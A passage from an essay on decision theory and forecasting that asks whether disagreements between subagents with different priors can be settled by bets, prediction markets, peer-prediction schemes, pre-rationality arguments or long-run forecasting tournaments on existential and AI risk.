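Suppose a government can choose a safe option that always yields 2 or a risky one that yields 1 or 3. In a third of cases, the government and the opposition both favour the safe option. In another third, both favour the risky one, which yields 3 four times out of five. In the remaining third, the government chooses the safe option against the opposition's advice. Babichenko describes two situations that would produce this record: either the opposition knows more, and the risky option would have yielded 3 in 80% of the disputed cases, or the government knows more, and it would have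 done so in only 40%. If both sides sincerely recommend what they think best, the public can't tell which situation it is in, however much of this data it collects.

The public can do better if both sides care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko studies tests that score each decision and average the scores. In one such test, the two sides choose at the same time between two options. The result is added to the government's score if the opposition recommended the same option, and subtracted if it didn't. Under this test, the better-informed side wins in the long run.

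Trying to win this test leads a government to make bad decisions. If everyone knows that one option yields 9 and the other yields 1, the government will choose the better option only one time in ten, because disagreeing with the opposition over a large result lowers its score so much. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the welfare that good decisions would produce, and tossing a coin already achieves half. If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, as oppositions usually do, no scoring test works for every case.

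More flexible arrangements largely avoid this drawback. The public could run the test only on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000, and reward good results the rest of the time. It could let the two sides take turns in charge and compare their results. Or it could ask both to forecast the result of whatever the government actually does, and favour the side with the smaller average error.

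Subagents' bets already work like this last arrangement. It succeeds in Babichenko's model because one side knows everything the other knows and more, so the side that forecasts better is also the better guide to options nobody tries. This needn't be true of subagents with different priors. B might forecast the familiar seed's harvests better than A year after year and gain nearly all the weight, even though A is right about the new seed.

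## Can a disagreement be settled without learning the truth?

If nobody will ever check a forecast against the facts, people may still be able to check it against other forecasts. Lehmann's review covers more than 25 schemes that reward people for reports nobody can verify, mostly by comparing each report with other people's. Whether such a scheme could help an agent's subagents depends on why they disagree.

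### Different evidence or different priors

Two people can start from the same prior and still disagree because they have seen different evidence. An abstract example in the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) can be applied to a car that won't start. Two mechanics agree that a flat battery is twice as likely as a broken starter, and that a broken starter is as likely as a blocked fuel line. The first has ruled out every fault except these three, so he thinks the battery is fine with probability 1/2. The second has also ruled out the fuel line, so he puts that probability at 1/3. Once the second tells the first that the fuel line is clear, the first lowers his probability to 1/3 too.

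In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the probabilities must be equal. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, later work showed that such people always reach agreement if they keep exchanging information. But the theorem requires them to be talking about the same thing, and *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) shows that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if they interpret a statement differently.

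Suppose subagents A and B have the same information, but A gives a claim probability 0.8 and B gives it 0.2. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because their priors differ, and Bayes' rule allows them to differ. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes Aumann's remark that a common prior "is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach".

Differences in priors may be rarer than they look. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Scott Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If the cause was different experiences, they had the same prior but different evidence, and sharing the evidence should help. The hard cases are those in which a difference remains after they have shared all their evidence.

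### A market that settles on its own last price

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that never needs the true answer. People arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier reports, and reports a probability. After every report there is a small fixed chance that the market closes, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The market then uses the last report, r, in place of the answer. Someone who moved the probability from q₀ to q₁ receives

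r × ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

A participant who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 points if the last report is 0.8, and loses 0.17 if the last report is 0.4. The last few participants get a flat fee instead, because they are close enough to the end to profit by swaying the final report.

Participants do best by reporting the value they expect r to have on average. The scheme therefore works if people expect the last report to match their own credence on average, which they do if they share a common prior. For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.6, and the last participant will know everything this person knows plus the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The last report will then be 0.86 with probability 0.56 and 0.27 with probability 0.44, which averages 0.6.

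Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They make five assumptions:

- Participants are rational and care only about their expected payment, and they all know this about one another.
- They share a prior over the answer and everyone's evidence, and they all know that they share it.
- Different evidence leads to different probabilities, so a report reveals what the person saw.
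- Given the true answer, one person's evidence carries no information about another's.
- Nobody's evidence is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

The market also needs plenty of participants, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing it on real people to future work.

The common prior is the assumption that matters most here. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using such a market to settle arguments about whether one claim is relevant to another. They imagined two groups of traders with different priors. If the groups ignored each other's reports and the last trader came from the first group, the market would pay everyone in the second group according to a prior they reject, so those traders would do better by changing their reports. Brown and McCormick conclude that traders need a common prior for the market to make them report truthfully. Their argument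 is informal, and they think traders might still be somewhat honest if their priors were similar.

The example above supports them. Suppose the last participant has heard all the first person's evidence and still has a credence of 0.3 before seeing the test. The first person now expects the last report to average 0.40, so 0.40 is the best figure for the first person to report, even though their own credence is still 0.6.

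### Paying A and B by the last report

For subagents, which already know one another's priors, the question is whether such a market would move weight to the subagent that is right.

Take A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, with equal weights and no private evidence. If the agent could observe the answer, a settled bet would multiply the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the claim were true, and by 1/4 if it were false. A last report of 0.8 counts as eight tenths of a "true" and two tenths of a "false". (The flat fee is left out here to keep the example small.) If A reports last, the ratio therefore changes by a factor of

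4^0.8 × (1/4)^0.2 = 4^0.6 = 2.3

A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.70 if A reports last and falls to 0.30 if B does. The claim, the evidence and both credences are the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from the order of reporting. After ten such claims with A always last, A would lead by about 4,000 to 1 without having been right about any of them.

Having the subagents take turns reporting last doesn't fix this. Suppose there is a third subagent, C, whose credence in each claim is 0.5, and all three start with equal weights. If A and B alternate in last place over ten claims, C's weight grows from 0.33 to 0.82 because its credence is never far from the last report. If all ten claims were true, ordinary settlement would have given A a weight of 0.99.

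If A and B had a common prior and the same evidence, they would have had the same credence from the start. The market therefore works only where there is no disagreement of this kind to settle. Brown and McCormick suspect that if the priors are very different, the market might amount to a vote.

### Predicting what other people will predict

Reciprocal scoring uses a group's opinion as a stand-in for the truth. Organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. Tetlock and co-authors recommend it for questions about human extinction because it gives feedback in days instead of decades. They call it a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps to predict things that people can check. It also needs rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing, so that forecasters do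 best by looking for the right answer.

Lehmann describes a randomised trial in which 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. Some had no incentive to be accurate, some earned more for being close to the truth, and some earned more for being close to the predictions of a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Those rewarded for matching the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. They were slightly less accurate than those rewarded for being close to the truth, but that difference could easily have been chance.

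This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the trial didn't have two similar teams predicting each other. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters were nearly always right, so predicting them would have been much like predicting the truth. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects, so the study couldn't show whether either team was accurate.

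Randomly chosen teams can agree closely even when their members don't. Suppose 60% of a large pool of forecasters share A's prior and 40% share B's. Both teams' medians will almost certainly be 0.8. A forecaster who shares B's prior but understands the game will also predict 0.8. The match between the teams shows only which view the majority holds.

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, and it is meant to give minority views a chance. People give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 70% or 30% of people would answer "yes", with equal probability. Those who favour "yes" treat their own view as a small piece of evidence and expect 58% to agree with them. Those who favour "no" expect 42% to say "yes". If the true share is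 70%, the average prediction is about 53%, so "yes" is more common than predicted and earns a reward.

That reasoning also relies on a common prior. Lehmann notes that the method makes it easy to check whether people have one, yet no study has reported doing so, and in some public datasets people's priors are very different. The method has a simpler problem with subagents. A and B already know what each other believes, so they predict each other's answers exactly. No answer is then more common than predicted, so no weight moves.

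The experiments mostly test whether people report what they believe, which was never in doubt for A and B. Researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty pays. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in votes on donating to a public good. When the money was real, 40% voted in favour, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical but voters had been told that honesty pays.

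Such schemes can even reduce honesty. When Gao and colleagues paid people for matching one another in a simple game, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. A control group on a flat wage told the truth more often. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these schemes for practical use yet.

### Checking a few claims at random

Some claims go unsettled only because checking them costs too much. Robin Hanson suggested using a lottery for these. Suppose two people have bet a total of $10 on a scientific question, a competent judge costs $5, and they are willing to spend at most a tenth of the pot on judging. They gamble the whole pot on a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If they win, they can pay the judge and leave $45 for whoever was right. If they lose, they don't need a judge, but each still had a reason to bet honestly.

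An agent can do this without the gamble by investigating a few claims chosen at random. Suppose A gives probability 0.8 to each of 200 similar claims and B gives each 0.2. The agent investigates five and finds that four are true. The ratio of A's weight to B's rises by a factor of 4⁴ × 1/4 = 64, so A's share of the weight rises from half to more than 98%. The agent then applies that weight to the other 195 claims. This seems reasonable because choosing at random makes the five a fair sample of the rest. The hospital had no such assurance, because it learned about younger patients and had to decide about older ones.

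But a random draw is a fair sample only of the claims that could have been drawn. If inquiry could settle 150 of the claims but not the other 50, the five results are evidence only about the 150. A and B might agree about all of those and disagree about the 50, and then no number of investigations would change their weights. Raising the stakes wouldn't help, because a bet on a claim that nobody can investigate is never settled. For a catastrophe, the agent could investigate only stand-ins such as near misses.

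Hanson considered questions that might never be resolved and proposed letting the judges declare them too vague to decide. People could then bet on the answer, with the bet counting only if the judges reach one. If nobody can answer the question, the bet is called off and no weight moves between subagents.

Hanson also argued that most people would accept the verdict of a diverse, independent group that had studied a question for long enough, because they expect they would come to agree with it. That may be true of people who haven't finished thinking. But if A and B have already considered everything the group could tell them, its verdict is just another opinion, and using it to settle their bet raises the same problem as using the last report.

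### Where did the priors come from?

Hanson (2006) offers another approach, which doesn't use bets. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, he argues that rational agents with different priors must also disagree about how those priors arose. If they can't honestly maintain that disagreement about origins, they should give up their different priors.

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson describes someone who learns that a probe has just changed their prior at random. They would probably want to reverse the change. A prior can therefore be suspect because of its origin, even if it breaks no law of probability.

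To make this precise, Hanson imagines each agent at a time before it has received its prior. Its beliefs at that point are its pre-prior, which covers both the state of the world and which agents will receive which priors. Hanson then proposes a condition called pre-rationality:

q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E)

Here p is the agent's prior, q is its pre-prior and E is any event. In words, if the agent started from its pre-prior and learned which priors everyone had received, it would arrive at its actual prior.

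In *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, Wei Dai describes a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will assign probability 0.6 or 0.4 to heads on a second coin. Pre-rationality requires the robot's pre-prior to give heads probability 0.6 if the robot receives the first prior and 0.4 if it receives the second. But the robot knows that the two tosses are unconnected, so both probabilities should be the same. The robot can't satisfy the condition unless it believes that the programmer's toss was somehow correlated with the second coin's outcome.

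The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose A accepts that chance decided which of them got 0.8 and which got 0.2, and that the opposite assignment was just as likely whether the claim is true or false. Then A's pre-prior must give the claim the same probability under either assignment, and pre-rationality allows that only if the two priors agree. To keep its own prior, each must believe, in Hanson's words, that "my prior had special origins". A must believe that its prior would have been high only when the claim was more likely to be true, and that B's prior carries no further information about the claim. B must believe that its own prior would have been low only when the claim was less likely to be true, and that A's prior adds nothing further.

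Hanson thinks people can rarely defend such a belief. If genes make one sister an optimist and the other a pessimist, each sister was equally likely to inherit either set of genes, and which set she got had nothing to do with the size of the universe. Some subagents are in a similar position. In Weitzman's model of climate damage, A and B differed only in a number, k, that set how much prior probability each gave to very large swings. If someone chose A's value because it made the algebra easier, A can't easily claim that the choice was based on facts about the climate.

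The argument needs fewer assumptions than Aumann's theorem in one respect, because the agents' pre-priors can differ. But it assumes that an agent can sensibly have a pre-prior, that the pre-prior should fit the prior as the condition requires, and that the agents agree closely enough about the process that produced their priors.

Wei Dai's main objection is that the condition doesn't tell an agent that fails it what to do. In an online discussion of Dai's post, Hanson suggested keeping the pre-prior and changing the prior to fit. But a robot that received the 0.6 prior may well have a pre-prior that gives heads 0.6 however the programmer's coin lands. Changing its prior to fit would then leave it at 0.6, and a robot that received 0.4 would likewise stay at 0.4. Hanson's repair would narrow the gap between A and B only if their pre-priors were already closer than their priors. If A's pre-prior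 gave the claim 0.7 and B's gave it 0.4, the gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.3, but they would still disagree about pre-priors.

Another participant in that discussion asked about a lottery whose prize is a kit for building an AI. A sensible person wins and builds an AI that gives every ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If a superstitious person had won instead, she would have built an AI that gave her own next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. The first AI seems entitled to regard the second as mistaken, even though both people had the same chance of winning the kit. Hanson agreed that the first AI isn't pre-rational by his definition, and said the argument was aimed mainly at people who all believe that none of them is crazy. This is a considerable concession, because A may think B's prior is unreasonable whatever process produced it.

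In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot's position, but doubts that the condition can persuade an agent that never had a pre-prior. Hanson replied that a constraint on rational belief can be useful even if it doesn't provide a method for meeting it from every starting point.

Supporters of common priors sometimes argue that people should reason as if they might have been born as someone else. Aaronson replies in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that this leads to a common prior only if everyone agrees on who they might have been. Someone who includes all humans will get a different answer from someone who includes only those able to follow the argument. Requiring them to agree on this assumes the kind of shared viewpoint the argument was meant to establish.

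Hanson's argument therefore gives A and B a reason to bring their priors closer together, but it doesn't determine which prior they should share. Demski finds it reasonable to average beliefs that differ only by genetic chance. If A and B want the same things and both adopt the mixture prior, the agent will make the same choices it would have made anyway. Giving up their separate priors would change its choices only if they adopted a prior other than the mixture, and the pre-rationality condition doesn't specify one.

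## How much disagreement is left unsettled?

In the earlier example, subagent A gives the claim G, which nobody can check, a probability of 0.1, and subagent B gives it 0.9. If G is the only question the agent considers, they disagree about every question. If the agent also considers three coin tosses that both subagents think are fair and unrelated to G, they agree about three questions out of four. The disagreement then seems smaller, although neither subagent has changed any of its credences.

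Adding coins can also raise the share of disputed claims, if we count compound claims such as "G is true and the first coin lands heads", to which A gives 0.05 and B gives 0.45. G on its own yields four claims (G, its opposite, one that is always true and one that is always false), and A and B disagree about two of them. With one coin, they disagree about 10 of 16 possible claims, and with three coins, about 80% of 65,536. Whether the same three coins raise or lower the share therefore depends on which claims are counted.

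Counting disagreements requires a privileged list of claims to count, and there doesn't seem to be one. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves describes a similar difficulty for rules that give every possibility an equal probability. Somebody is about to draw a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/n if you divide them into n colours, and neither division is especially natural.

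### What a disagreement costs

A better measure looks at decisions. If A and B recommend the same action, their disagreement costs nothing on that occasion. If they recommend different actions, each can estimate how much the agent would lose by following the other. For A, the cost is

(expected value of A's choice, according to A) − (expected value of B's choice, according to A)

Multiplying this by how often the decision comes up, and adding up all the agent's decisions, gives the total cost of following B, as A sees it. B has a total of its own. Both totals are needed, because no observation can show whose estimates to use. (This assumes that A and B want the same things.)

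In the hospital example, A and B always differ by one month about how much life the drug adds for patients over 75, and its side effects are as bad as losing three months of life. They give opposite advice only if the trial in younger patients shows an average gain between 2.5 and 3.5 months. Before the trial, both think there is about a 24% chance of that. Averaged over all possible results, A expects patients to lose 0.10 months each if the hospital follows B's advice, and B expects them to lose 0.14 months each if it follows A's. Both losses are far smaller than the one-month gap between their estimates.

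Feedback matters as much as the size of the gap between the subagents' probabilities. Suppose a bakery's customers ask for more than 100 loaves on any given day with probability 0.7, as A believes, while B puts the probability at 0.5. A takes about four weeks on average to build a ten-to-one lead over B. If the two recommend different batch sizes, the bakery may lose money for a month or so, and after that it will mostly follow A's better advice.

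Suppose a country has to bury nuclear waste in either clay or granite. A and B both expect either rock to hold for 200 years. For the centuries after that, A gives clay a 20% chance of leaking and granite a 10% chance, and B gives the reverse. If a leak would cost $10 billion, each expects the other's choice to cost $1 billion more on average than its own. If the country builds five sites before the 200 years are up, its starting weights on A and B will decide the rock for all five, and later evidence would come too late to help, as with the city's sea wall.

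### Bets on whole theories

A subagent's opinions about next year and about the year 2300 usually come from the same theory. If that theory makes bad predictions for next year, the subagent loses weight on every question, including those about the distant future.

Suppose subagents A and B start with equal weights and hold rival theories of how ice sheets melt. Over the next few years, scientists will take 20 measurements that both theories treat as independent. A gives each measurement a 0.7 probability of coming out high, and B gives each 0.4. If 14 come out high, A's weight grows to about 40 times B's. A's credence that a certain ice sheet will be gone by 2300 is 0.8, and B's is 0.3. The agent's own credence therefore rises from 0.55 to 0.79, although no bet about 2300 has settled.

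The best reason to expect little disagreement to be left unsettled is that real theories rest on few independent assumptions, so it is hard to change what a theory implies about the distant future without changing what it implies about next year. People's forecasts seem to be partly linked in this way. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores on AI benchmarks. But Epoch AI also points out that two people might expect the same scores and still disagree about when such AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a worse measure of progress towards it.

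### Theories that make the same predictions

In principle, any theory about ice sheets has a variant that makes the same predictions until 2200 and reverses its conclusions afterwards. No bet that settles before 2200 can move weight between the two.

Suppose T gives a distant claim a probability of 0.9 and a rival theory, U, gives it 0.1. Each has a variant that makes the same near-term predictions but disagrees about the distant claim, so T's variant gives it 0.1 and U's variant gives it 0.9. The agent starts with equal weights on T and U. T's near-term predictions then succeed, and U's fail so badly that U and its variant lose almost all their weight.

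| Starting weight of each theory relative to its variant | Agent's credence before the bets | Credence after the bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In the first row, T's success gives the agent no evidence about the distant claim. In the other rows it does, but only because the agent favoured the plain theories from the start, and the bets can't test whether it was right to favour them.

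Most people would favour T because it is simpler. One way to make this precise is to halve a theory's starting weight for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. Suppose it takes 5 extra digits to say that the theory's conclusions reverse at some point, and another 10 to pick out one of 1,024 possible years. Each variant then starts with 1/32,768 of T's weight, and the 1,024 variants together have 1/32. Specifying the year therefore makes each variant less likely without making a reversal less likely overall.

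The length of a theory also depends on the language it is written in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In a language with words like that, the theory that reverses may be shorter, because the plain theory may need the extra clause. A preference for simplicity is therefore part of the agent's prior too. It seems sensible, and an agent that has it can usually ignore contrived variants, unless the stakes they describe are large enough to make up for their small weight.

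Not every rival is contrived. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, gives a deliberately outrageous argument for starting a nuclear war. Suppose such a war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into being more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% a century to 1.9%. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel uses the example to show that people can easily invent such stories for either side and have no good way to judge between them. Survival would be slow to separate the two estimates, since a subagent that puts the risk at 1.9% a century would need about 226,000 years of it to build a ten-to-one lead over one that puts it at 2%.

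Logic therefore guarantees that some rival theories will remain after every bet is settled, but it doesn't determine how much weight they should get. That depends on which theories the agent takes seriously to begin with, so it helps to look at the theories informed people actually hold.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups' main disagreement was over the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the median expert in a relevant field put at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

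By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two sides were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored both rules, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

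An overall tie would leave two subagents with roughly the weights they started with, but the questions about AI alone would change those weights. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
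| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose each group were a subagent and both started with equal weight. If the four results were independent, the experts would now outweigh the other group by about 65 to 1, and the agent's credence in extinction by 2100 would have risen from 3.5% to 5.9%. But the four results probably have a common cause, since language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If we count them as one surprise, using the average probabilities in the last row, the ratio is only 2.5 to 1 and the credence is 4.6%. In both cases, the experts gain influence over the extinction forecast because their forecasts about mathematics tests were less wrong.

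In this tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust.

This counts against the idea that good forecasters tend to share a view about extinction. It counts less against the argument about whole theories, because many of the 38 questions had little to do with anyone's theory of extinction. For example, both groups were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen, but someone can make that mistake without being wrong about AI.

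The participants most worried about AI and those least worried disagreed widely about extinction, but the tournament's report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. Bets on those indicators would shift little weight from one group to the other, whatever happened.

Later questions may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would multiply the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by nine, while a "no" would reduce it by only 8%.

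By contrast, a serious accident might settle very little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happened, the superforecaster's weight relative to the expert's would grow by a factor of only 1.13. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress would therefore alarm many experts, but it would shift weight between two of them only if they had disagreed about how likely rapid progress was.

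### Looking for a question that would settle it

In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had received more attention since the release of GPT-4.

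Both groups also searched for cruxes, the questions whose answers would do the most to change their minds. Most had to have an answer by 2030. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

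The reason better cruxes are hard to find is partly mathematical. Suppose a worried forecaster at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree that a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the worried forecaster will move to 6.2% and the sceptic to 3.4%. If it doesn't, they will move to 29.7% and 0.4%. (Rosenberg and colleagues use movements of this size to illustrate an informative question for each side.) The gap between them will then be either 2.8 points or 29.3 points. The probability-weighted average of these is 24 points, the same as their current gap.

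A consistent forecaster's credence today is the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, so two people who give a crux the same probability can't expect its answer to bring them closer on average. They can expect that only if they give the crux different probabilities, and a bet on the crux also needs different probabilities to move any weight. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that people who disagree a lot would probably disagree less already if a single question were likely to shrink their disagreement much.

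Some of the gap may close, but slowly. Asked whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. Evidence will eventually bear on the disagreement about dates, because the worried group loses some weight with each decade in which AI does not take over. But both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so its arrival alone would hardly show which group was right.

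Other differences were more basic. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These look like the whole theories the hopeful argument relies on, but they mostly did not lead to different forecasts for 2030.

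### What people can show about subagents

People may be more stubborn than subagents. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say it would be puzzling if Bayesian agents had argued for four months without moving one another. It is less puzzling if the participants were looking for evidence for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

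A subagent that predicts badly loses weight no matter how stubborn it is. The failure to persuade people therefore shows little about how much weight would move between subagents. The forecasts are more useful because they show where bets could have moved weight and where the two sides made similar predictions.

People sometimes change their minds when they can run an experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents about whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

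The participants also covered only a small range of possible theories. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk. Nobody in either study argued that AI would behave well until 2200 and then turn hostile. An agent that includes such a theory among its subagents will have disagreements that no panel of forecasters could show, and an agent that copies only the views of real people will miss some disagreements. Human disagreement is therefore a rough guide to which theories deserve some weight, but a poor estimate of how much disagreement would remain after unlimited evidence.

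### Do distant effects fade or cancel out?

Disagreements about later centuries would do the agent no harm if its actions made no difference after a few decades, but the effects of an action probably grow with each generation. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can affect which children they conceive, and then everything those children and their descendants do. The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects more or less fade out, but Greaves thinks Smart was wrong to compare distant consequences to the last ripples on a pond.

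Greaves also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. That could easily outweigh the benefit of crossing the road safely.

But the effects can cancel in expectation, which is what matters for a decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If A and B both give the two stories equal probability, the possibility of a dictator doesn't change the advice either gives. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and doesn't think they are a problem.

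This relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities should get equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. As the book covers showed, the principle fails if people apply it to every way of dividing up the possibilities. Greaves believes that some restricted version is true, though nobody yet knows exactly how to state it. Without such a version, a subagent could be 90% sure that helping the old lady, rather than not helping her, produces the dictator, and no bet would settle in time to correct it.

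Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. Charities hand out bednets to protect children from malaria, and evaluators count the lives saved. Saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments aren't symmetric, so indifference doesn't apply. Suppose each life saved is worth 60 years to the child. If A thinks the later effects add 30 years of benefit and B thinks they do 100 years of harm, A will recommend bednets and B won't. A thinks following B would lose 90 years for each child, and B thinks following A would lose 40. In Greaves's account, too, cluelessness arises when reasonable credences disagree about which action is best.

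Greaves is unsure how much this should worry anyone, because choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children raises the same difficulty, and most people manage to decide. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives a more convincing reason for distant effects to fade. Many attempts to improve the future aim to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Later events may erase the difference an attempt makes, either because they end the better state or because they would have brought it about anyway. If the chance of such an event is r each year, the difference lasts 1/r years on average.

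The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, on average. Research on preventing pandemics might avert a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by three in a billion, and that averting one would preserve 10 billion years of healthy life each year until some event undid the difference. If A puts r, the annual chance of such an event, at 0.1%, A values the research at 30,000 years of healthy life. If B puts r at 1%, B values it at 3,000. A would fund the research and B the public health programmes, because they disagree about how fast effects fade. A century without such an event would give A a lead of only 2.5 to 1.

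Track records can't yet settle disagreements about the far future. Tarsney cites evidence that forecasts get less accurate as they look further ahead, but he knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead whose accuracy could be measured. He concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

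Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably expect an action available today to do noticeable good more than a billion years from now, because small chances of losing the benefit compound. Schwitzgebel still supports efforts to improve the next several hundred years. Even if effects fade at B's rate of 1% a year, there is plenty to disagree about over that period. On average, 61% of an effect remains after 50 years and 5% after 300, but only 0.004% after 1,000. For an agent that accepts this rate, the most consequential disagreements are likely to be about the next century or two, because the effects will not have faded by then and a bet on them would not settle before the agent has to act.

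## Does a lasting spread make the agent's own credences imprecise?

A hospital treats patients in a certain kind of coma, and nobody will ever find out whether they feel pain. Let G now be the claim that they do. Subagent A gives G a probability of 0.9, and subagent B gives it 0.1. A painkiller would spare each patient 100 units of suffering if G is true, and its side effects do 30 units of harm either way. A therefore expects the painkiller to do 60 units of good on balance, and B expects it to do 20 units of harm.

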